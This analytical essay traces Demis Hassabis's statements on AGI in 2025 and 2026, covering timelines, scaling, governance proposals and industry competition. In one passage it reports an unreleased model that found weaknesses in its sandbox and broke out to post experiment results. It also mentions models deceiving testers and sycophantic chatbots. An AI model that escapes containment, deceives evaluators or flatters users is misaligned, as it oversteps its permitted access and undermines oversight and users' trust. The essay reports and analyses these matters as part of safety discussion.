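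A solid ball rolling from rest down a ten-degree slope covers about 2.4 metres in two seconds. If a model makes the acceleration 10% too high, the ball ends up 24 centimetres too far down the slope. Hardly anyone watching would notice the error, but a robot using that model to reach for the ball would miss it.

These tests also count against Hassabis's claim earlier in the conversation that a system able to generate a realistic world must in some sense have understood it. Veo had learned how the world looks well enough to render liquids and reflections that impressed him, but it still got simple mechanics slightly wrong.

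### Scaling and "proto-AGI"

A year earlier, many people had expected scaling, which means improving models by adding computing power, data and parameters, to stop producing gains. Hassabis said DeepMind had never seen that happen. Returns were diminishing, in that a new version no longer doubled every benchmark score, but he complained that people took this to mean there were no returns at all. As an illustration, suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power removes a fifth of a model's errors. A hundred errors become 80, then 64, then 51. Each increase removes fewer errors than the last, but the model keeps improving. Hassabis thought the gains from Gemini 3 were well worth the investment.

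Hassabis put about half of DeepMind's effort into scaling and half into innovation, and bet that AGI would need both. This view was convenient for him, because he also said that DeepMind had the broadest and deepest group of researchers and would do best if the field needed new ideas. But his list of gaps supports it, since making a model bigger will not by itself let it keep learning after release.

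When Fry asked what came closest to his vision of AGI, Hassabis named Gemini 3, Genie, SIMA and Nano Banana Pro, an image generator built on Gemini that could label the parts of an aircraft in a picture. He said DeepMind would eventually have to merge these into one big model, which "might start becoming" a candidate for proto-AGI. His caution was justified, because merging the projects would not necessarily make any of their abilities reliable.

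### Can a Turing machine model everything?

Fry asked whether there were things that people could do and machines never would. Hassabis said the limits of a Turing machine were the central question of his life. He would like to build AGI, treat it as a simulation of the mind and compare it with the real thing. Whatever the simulation lacked, perhaps creativity, dreaming or consciousness, would be what is special about people. He guessed that a Turing machine could model everything in the universe, and he was "working on that basis until physics shows me otherwise". When Fry mentioned the warmth of the studio lights and the feel of the desk, Hassabis said a classical computer could replicate those too, because they were ultimately information.

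For the opposing view, Hassabis cited the physicist Roger Penrose, who believes that consciousness depends on quantum effects in the brain. Hassabis took this to mean that conscious machines would have to wait for quantum computers. In his published work, Penrose makes the stronger claim that human understanding involves physics that no computation can reproduce. If he is right, quantum computers would not help either, because in principle they can calculate only what a Turing machine can, though they do some calculations far faster.

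Hassabis's friends in quantum computing have a good argument about speed. In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis answered that most things in nature, from the behaviour of a cell to the orbit of a planet, have a stable structure that has survived over time, and they discussed whether a neural network could learn that structure as a shortcut. AlphaFold is good evidence that such shortcuts exist for proteins, but not that they exist everywhere. Hassabis also told Fry that nobody had found anything non-computable in the universe. This is weaker support than it sounds, because every finite list of measurements has some program that can reproduce it, and scientists only ever have finite lists.

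AGI does not depend on whether a computer can be conscious, unless Penrose is right that understanding, as well as consciousness, cannot be computed. Hassabis defines AGI by what a system can do, and a machine could in principle do all of it without feeling anything.

### Five to ten years

In December 2025, Hassabis put DeepMind's timeline for AGI at "five to 10 years", in contrast to the "very short timelines" of some other people. That means between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. The twenty-year plan of 2010 pointed to about 2030, and in August 2024 he spoke of "the next decade", which ran to 2034.

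Hassabis's estimate barely changed in those sixteen months. Its upper end moved from 2034 to 2035, roughly keeping pace with the calendar, so he still put AGI at most ten years away. In 2024 he had joked about projects whose completion dates keep receding, and the upper end of his own range was receding in the same way. He also added a lower bound, though the twenty-year plan had already implied one.

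These dates are estimates. In another 2025 interview, The Big Interview, Hassabis put the chance of AGI "in the next five to 10 years" at about 50%. In the same answer he said the twenty-year mission, which would end in 2030, was "dead on track". The two statements are hard to reconcile, because a project with an even chance of finishing by 2035 is not really on track for 2030.

Legg looked much more optimistic. He told Fry that he still gave even odds of AGI by 2028, a forecast he traced to his blog in 2009. (On the podcast in 2022 he had said around 2030.) But he meant "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. He would test for it in two stages. The system would first have to match typical human performance on every task in a large set. A team allowed to look inside the system would then have a month or two to find an ordinary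 cognitive task it failed, and one failure would disqualify it.

In his Google DeepMind interview, Legg said full AGI covers everything human minds can achieve, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. He expected it three to six years after minimal AGI, or between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028, which is within Hassabis's range. Hassabis had been asking for a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize since 2019, so he probably meant something close to Legg's full AGI, and most of the apparent disagreement between the two founders comes from how they define AGI.

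### Which gaps narrowed in 2026

The clearest progress was in the use of thinking time and tools. Hassabis said at Stanford that 2026 was the year agents and tool use became "genuinely useful" in people's work, though he added that it was still early days. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude appeared in November, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after a computer had checked it. Hassabis had wanted models to use tools for such checks, which work best in mathematics because nobody has to trust the model's own judgment of its answer.

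The proof is weaker evidence on consistency, because one of AI's best results doesn't show how badly it can still perform, which was Hassabis's complaint. In October 2026 he still expected AGI to differ from existing models in thinking consistently and having original ideas, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). In January he had told a podcast at Davos that AGI needed one or two more breakthroughs, and the summary by Stellar Moments lists continual learning and world models among the topics discussed. The case for progress is much weaker on three other gaps, because a proof and a useful agent don't show that models now learn after release, decline questions they can't answer or simulate a rolling ball accurately.

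### From ten years to three

Hassabis nevertheless moved his dates much closer during 2026. On 20 January he still called talk of the singularity, an era that AI transforms beyond recognition, "very premature" (Stellar Moments, *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age*, 2026). A few months later he closed a Google event by saying that people would look back and realise they had been standing in the foothills of the singularity. He explained at Stanford that several things had arrived sooner than he had expected.

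His April and October estimates appear in 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Stanford figure comes from McDowell's transcript, which prints 2030 as "20, 30". The July figure comes from The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, a summary of an interview with Semafor.

| Date | Estimate | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
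| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 (published) | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| July 2026 | Two to five years | 2028 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

This time the estimate did change. Over ten months, the start of the range moved about two years earlier and the end about six years earlier.

Hassabis changed jobs between the last two estimates. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over running the laboratory day to day. Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping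 aside* (2026).

He may well have meant it, but there were other reasons for a change of CEO. Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. Nolan (2026) also reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer had left for OpenAI and that John Jumper, who shared the Nobel prize with Hassabis, had left for Anthropic. The note gave no date for AGI, and because it was written to explain his departure in these circumstances, it is not strong evidence about when AGI will arrive.

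Hassabis gave the October estimate in an interview with The Wall Street Journal. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he still defined AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, so he had not obviously shortened the timeline by loosening his definition. 澎湃新闻 links his confidence partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he also runs. In February Isomorphic reported more than twice AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases of predicting how proteins and smaller molecules fit together. That result is good, but it comes from a specialised system and has little bearing on when a general one will arrive. The usefulness of agents is a better reason for bringing the date forward.

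In The Big Interview in 2025, Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, and the interviewer replied that some of his peers were saying two or three. By October 2026, Hassabis was also saying two or three years, which put his whole range before 2030 for the first time.

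## December 2025: the commercial race, cooperation and society

Fry brought up competition by quoting Hassabis's recent remark that, given the choice, he would have kept AI "in the lab for longer" and built more tools like AlphaFold, perhaps even finding a cure for cancer. She asked whether the world had lost something by not taking the slower route. He thought it had "lost and gained something".

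### The plan to keep AI in the lab

In *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis described the plan he had made fifteen or twenty years earlier, when almost nobody worked on AI. Researchers would move towards AGI in small steps, analysing what each system did and how safe it was before building the next. Meanwhile, they would use the same techniques to build and release specialised scientific tools. His example was AlphaFold, because it combines general methods such as transformers with methods specific to proteins. The public would get the medical and scientific benefits while AGI stayed in the laboratory.

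At Stanford in 2026, according to McDowell's transcript, Hassabis said that under this plan AGI might have arrived ten years later, but nobody would have had to wait that long for cures. The plan's merit therefore depends on how much of AI's benefit needs a general system. AlphaFold, which three million researchers in 190 countries have used, shows that some of it does not. But Hassabis also said that there should be twenty AlphaFolds by now, and there aren't. Protein folding had a clear goal and a large set of solved examples, whereas cancer is many diseases, and trials on patients take years however fast the computer is.

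The plan also depended on everyone else waiting. Google published the transformer in 2017, and after that any well-funded company could try to build a chatbot. Hassabis could keep DeepMind's work in the lab, but he couldn't make OpenAI do the same, so going slowly was probably possible only while few people believed in AGI.

Hassabis thought the world had lost room for careful science. The success of chatbots had created a "pretty crazy race condition", with companies and even countries rushing to overtake each other. He also saw benefits. Money had poured into the field and sped up progress, and ordinary people could use models only a couple of months behind the best ones, which helped them and their governments understand what was coming. It is odd that he counted faster progress as a benefit, since he wanted to go slowly. In a July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning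 of a New Age*, he wrote that advances were "outpacing our understanding of the technology".

### Too little time to build institutions

Hassabis worried that countries were not working together on AI, and was surprised that so few people were discussing it. He called his own timeline of five to ten years "not long" for building institutions. He thought the existing ones were fragmented and lacked influence, and that geopolitical tension made agreement harder than ever. He pointed to climate change as a warning of how hard it is to agree on anything.

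The history of nuclear governance supports his point about timing. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. By October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years, which leaves even less time.

Relations between the companies were a smaller obstacle. Hassabis said he got on with nearly all the other AI leaders, though some of them did not get on with each other. He added that they were in perhaps the most ferocious capitalist competition ever. He said he loved competing but hoped everyone understood that more was at stake than companies' success.

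He saw two ways governments might come to support international cooperation. One was that people would notice AI getting more powerful in the products they used every day, and their concern would reach politicians. In 2026 Jonathan Levin, Stanford's president, told him that surveys showed very negative views of AI in the United States, and Hassabis replied that the public was right to be worried. But voters who worry about jobs or privacy may ask for laws at home without caring much about common standards with China.

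### The warning shot

Fry asked whether it would take an incident to make everyone pay attention. Hassabis hoped not, but thought rogue nations, rogue organisations or people building on open-source models might cause one. He said any incident would "hopefully" be medium-sized and serve as a warning shot, after which countries might agree on basic standards.

The best reason to expect a limited accident is that AI systems improve gradually. Weak systems make clumsy mistakes, and people catch them before stronger systems can make worse ones. This is plausible for ordinary faults, but less so for deliberate attacks, where the attacker chooses the scale, or for a model that can deceive its testers, which might not cause a smaller accident first as a warning. Software also has few natural limits on damage, because a flaw in a popular model is present everywhere people use it.

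The accident has to be large enough to make governments act but small enough to recover from, and nobody controls its size. Suppose accidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size. Then, of those large enough to make governments act, one in ten will be at least ten times larger than necessary, and one in a hundred at least a hundred times larger. If accidents become only three times rarer with each tenfold increase, those fractions are one in three and one in nine.

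Past disasters give mixed evidence on whether an AI accident would lead to agreement. Five months after the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, countries adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents. The convention was modest, much like the "basic standards" Hassabis had in mind, and no one disputed where the accident had happened. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet the World Health Organization's members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until 2025, and the United States stayed out. An AI accident could easily resemble Covid-19. Countries might argue over who caused it, and a country that blamed it on an attack by a rival might decide to build AI faster.

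The first large scare came in 2026, over what AI could do in cybersecurity. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the Trump administration as hands-off before the "Mythos scare", named after an Anthropic model. Fears about cyberattacks then led the administration to improvise regulation twice, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

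So a scare changed policy without a disaster, which is better than Hassabis had feared. But the result was American action against American companies, and the fragmentation that worried him remained. In July China's president, Xi Jinping, called for global collaboration on AI while China promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

### Will customers punish the "cowboy operations"?

Hassabis thought most of the main laboratories were trying to be responsible, and that the market would help keep them so. A company that rents an AI agent wants to know what the agent may do and what stops it from ruining the company's data, so he expected businesses to avoid the "cowboy operations".

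This is right about harms to the customer, such as deleted files, leaked secrets or payments to the wrong supplier. Customers notice these quickly and can take their business elsewhere. They have much less reason to pay to protect strangers. Suppose a safeguard costs a firm £10,000 a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of £2 million in damage. If the firm would bear all the damage, the safeguard is worth £20,000 a year to it, and the firm should buy it. If other people would bear £1.9 million of the damage, the safeguard is worth only £1,000 a year to the firm.

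Customers also have little influence over what a laboratory does before it has anything for sale. The rogue actors Hassabis mentioned a moment later are also customers, or users of free models. Someone planning an attack would prefer the cowboys' systems because they have fewer guardrails.

### Agents in two to three years

Hassabis said agents made him most apprehensive about the next decade. He called the AI of 2025 passive because a person supplies the question and the energy, and the system returns an answer. Agents would be more autonomous, which would make them both more useful and riskier. He was "quite worried" about what they could do in two or three years, by the end of 2027 or 2028. Google DeepMind was working on cyber defence to prepare for perhaps millions of agents on the internet.

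Some of the trouble came sooner. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes an unreleased OpenAI model that had conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment. One instruction was to use GitHub, but OpenAI was running the model in a sandbox without general internet access. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, then used them to break out and post the results. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and built new safeguards. It concluded that developers must monitor an agent's whole task, because steps that look harmless individually can cause harm together.

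In that case, a model pursued a harmless goal too hard inside a company that was watching it. Attackers have agents too. The same newsletter links to a report that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had faced a fully autonomous cyberattack. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to fight the attack because the guardrails on American models hindered its defence. Guardrails that stop attackers can therefore also stop defenders, unless companies can tell them apart. In July, Google initially limited 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing software flaws, to governments and trusted partners. This helps those partners, but small organisations with poor security also need defending.

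### Chatbots that flatter

Fry said some people already spend so long talking to chatbots that they radicalise themselves, and asked how to avoid "echo chambers of one". Hassabis agreed that overly sycophantic systems, which reinforce whatever users believe, had been really bad for people. He did not want AI to repeat social media companies' mistake of maximising the time users spend on their products.

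His remedy was a "scientific personality" that he had helped design for Gemini 3. It was meant to be warm and brief, and to push back in a friendly way on claims that make no sense, such as that the Earth is flat. Every user would get this base personality and could then adjust how humorous or talkative it was.

The flat Earth is an easy case because the answer is known. A user who believes that colleagues are plotting against them may be right, and the chatbot has only that user's account. Hassabis also admitted that people want support and encouragement from these systems. Commercial incentives conflict with responsibility here, because flattering customers often satisfies them. His argument about business buyers therefore does not apply to the public.

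### The bubble, and a revolution in a decade

Hassabis thought parts of the AI industry were probably in a bubble. He gave the example of start-ups that had barely begun work but raised their first money at valuations of tens of billions of dollars, which he considered unsustainable in general. He said large technology companies had more real business behind their valuations, though that remained to be seen. He called the excitement an "overreaction to the underreaction", because investors who once thought AI was impossible now talked about nothing else.

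He did not worry much about a crash, because Google could put Gemini into search, email and YouTube whether or not new AI products made money. That should reassure Google's shareholders, but a crash would still hurt smaller firms and their staff, and might leave the field to a few large companies. It might also slow the race he complained about, though he did not raise this with Fry. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a month later he thought shortages of memory chips and a retreat from open research were limiting how fast AI could scale. Such a retreat is a poor safeguard, because secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faults.

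He expected AI to change the whole economy, with an effect "10 times bigger" than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century. He had been reading about that period and credited it with modern medicine and a fall in child mortality. It also put different groups out of work at different times, and society had to invent unions and other institutions to restore some balance. He wanted to plan ahead for such dislocation this time.

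Hassabis never said what would be ten times bigger, and the implied growth rate depends on it. If the Industrial Revolution doubled output per person in a century, a gain ten times as large would raise it to eleven times its starting level, which would take growth of about 27% a year over a decade. If he meant ten doublings, output per person would have to double every year. China averaged about 10% a year at its fastest. At Stanford he complained that economists kept asking where AI was in the GDP figures, but that is a reasonable question given a forecast like this.

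#### Basic income and voting with credits

Legg had told Fry that exchanging labour for resources would no longer work after AGI. Hassabis thought universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might be part of the solution, but saw it as an add-on to the present system. He was more interested in something like direct democracy. A community would receive money, and residents would use credits to vote on whether to spend it on a playground, a tennis court or an extra classroom. Someone would then measure how well the choice turned out, and people who kept backing popular projects would have more influence next time.

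He offered this as an idea that economist friends were brainstorming, and it has a problem. Suppose 60 residents always prefer projects for children and 40 prefer projects for the elderly. The 60 win, most people are pleased, and each winner's vote grows by 10%. After ten rounds, the 60 hold about 80% of the voting power. The scheme has rewarded them for being in the majority, whether or not they chose wisely. It also covers only how public money is spent, and leaves open how households would get an income once their labour is worth little.

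Hassabis last asked what happens to people's sense of purpose if they no longer need to work, and he had no answer. *The Day After AGI*, dig.watch's summary of his debate with Amodei at Davos in January 2026, reports that Amodei predicted half of entry-level white-collar jobs could vanish within one to five years. Hassabis was calmer about the near term and expected new and perhaps more meaningful jobs to appear. Both thought nobody could predict the job market after AGI. In September Google DeepMind set up an institute to work on such questions, including how to give everyone a stake in the growth (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

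### A race to the bottom

Six months after telling Fry that the market would reward responsible companies, Hassabis told his Stanford audience that AI companies were in a prisoners' dilemma. Making a model safer takes time, so a laboratory that skips the work gains an advantage, and the others feel pressure to follow. He called this a race to the bottom. Both claims can be true, since customers reward reliable products but companies also gain by releasing first. Still, the pressure to release first makes his claim about the market much less comforting.

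Here is a simple version with invented scores, in which a higher number is better for the laboratory. Laboratory A's score comes first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains a point by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So they both rush and score 2, when they could both have scored 3 if both took care. A penalty of more than one point for rushing would make taking care the better choice for each.

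In his July essay, Hassabis asked the United States to create a standards body for the most advanced models, similar to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, for signs of deception and for attempts to get round safeguards. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if things became serious enough. The pause Hassabis had imagined in 2022 had nobody to organise it.

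The proposal was for a national body. Kellerman concluded in *AI* that Hassabis thought it better to start in one country than not at all, and Hassabis himself hoped that international standards would follow. He told Axios he wanted the body working "before year-end". Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering something very similar.

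Critics objected to letting companies pay for their own inspector. Kahn gives the example of FINRA, which labelled no brokers as high-risk in its first year with the power to do so, although one consultancy counted at least 13 that qualified. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the rules compulsory. His point about compulsory rules matters most, because a voluntary scheme does not penalise rushing and so leaves the dilemma unchanged. Kahn adds that a country building a model for its own military would not care about access to the American market.

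### Support for a slowdown, and Google's pace

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. A few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Altman and Musk agreed. Hassabis then posted that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", as Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports. President Trump said "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers.

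A month later Hassabis sounded much less keen on regulation. According to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese report on his Wall Street Journal interview, he argued that it is a mistake to regulate something nobody fully understands, and that bad rules do more harm than none. That is hard to reconcile with requiring models to pass a test before sale. He may have meant detailed laws rather than tests that experts revise every few months. But his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, said in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that the sooner regulation came, the better.

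Meanwhile, Google was releasing models faster. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst quoted by Kahn, had already called the July proposal a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry determined to race ahead.

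Hassabis had already answered this kind of criticism in his interview with Fry. He said Google DeepMind tried to compete and do rigorous science at the same time, and he thought it was "getting that balance right". At Stanford he added that his company was only one actor among several. This is a fair reason not to stop alone, but it does not justify any particular speed. Google could give outside testers 30 days with every new model without waiting for its rivals to agree. Since August he has also had less control over the pace. Fortune (2026) reported that after he gave up the chief executive's job, staff wondered whether he would keep real influence over DeepMind's direction.

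### AI that improves itself

In November Hassabis talked to the investor Reid Hoffman about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors. According to 新浪网's summary, *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕，AI主要作用应该是推进科学和医学* (2026), he feared that a closed loop without human review could move faster than people can control and produce an intelligence they struggle to understand. He wanted developers to isolate agents, monitor their behaviour and keep the ability to correct or stop them. He also wanted specialist outside evaluators, and wanted laboratories to attack each other's models to find weaknesses.

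Two weeks later his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named recursive self-improvement as a major reason for the laboratory's progress and faster releases, in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Hassabis had feared removing people from the process, whereas at Google they are still involved, with AI helping scientists to design, train and debug the next model. But reviewers can only check what they can understand and have time to read. As AI does more of the work and releases come closer together, their approval could become a formality long before anyone decides to do without it.
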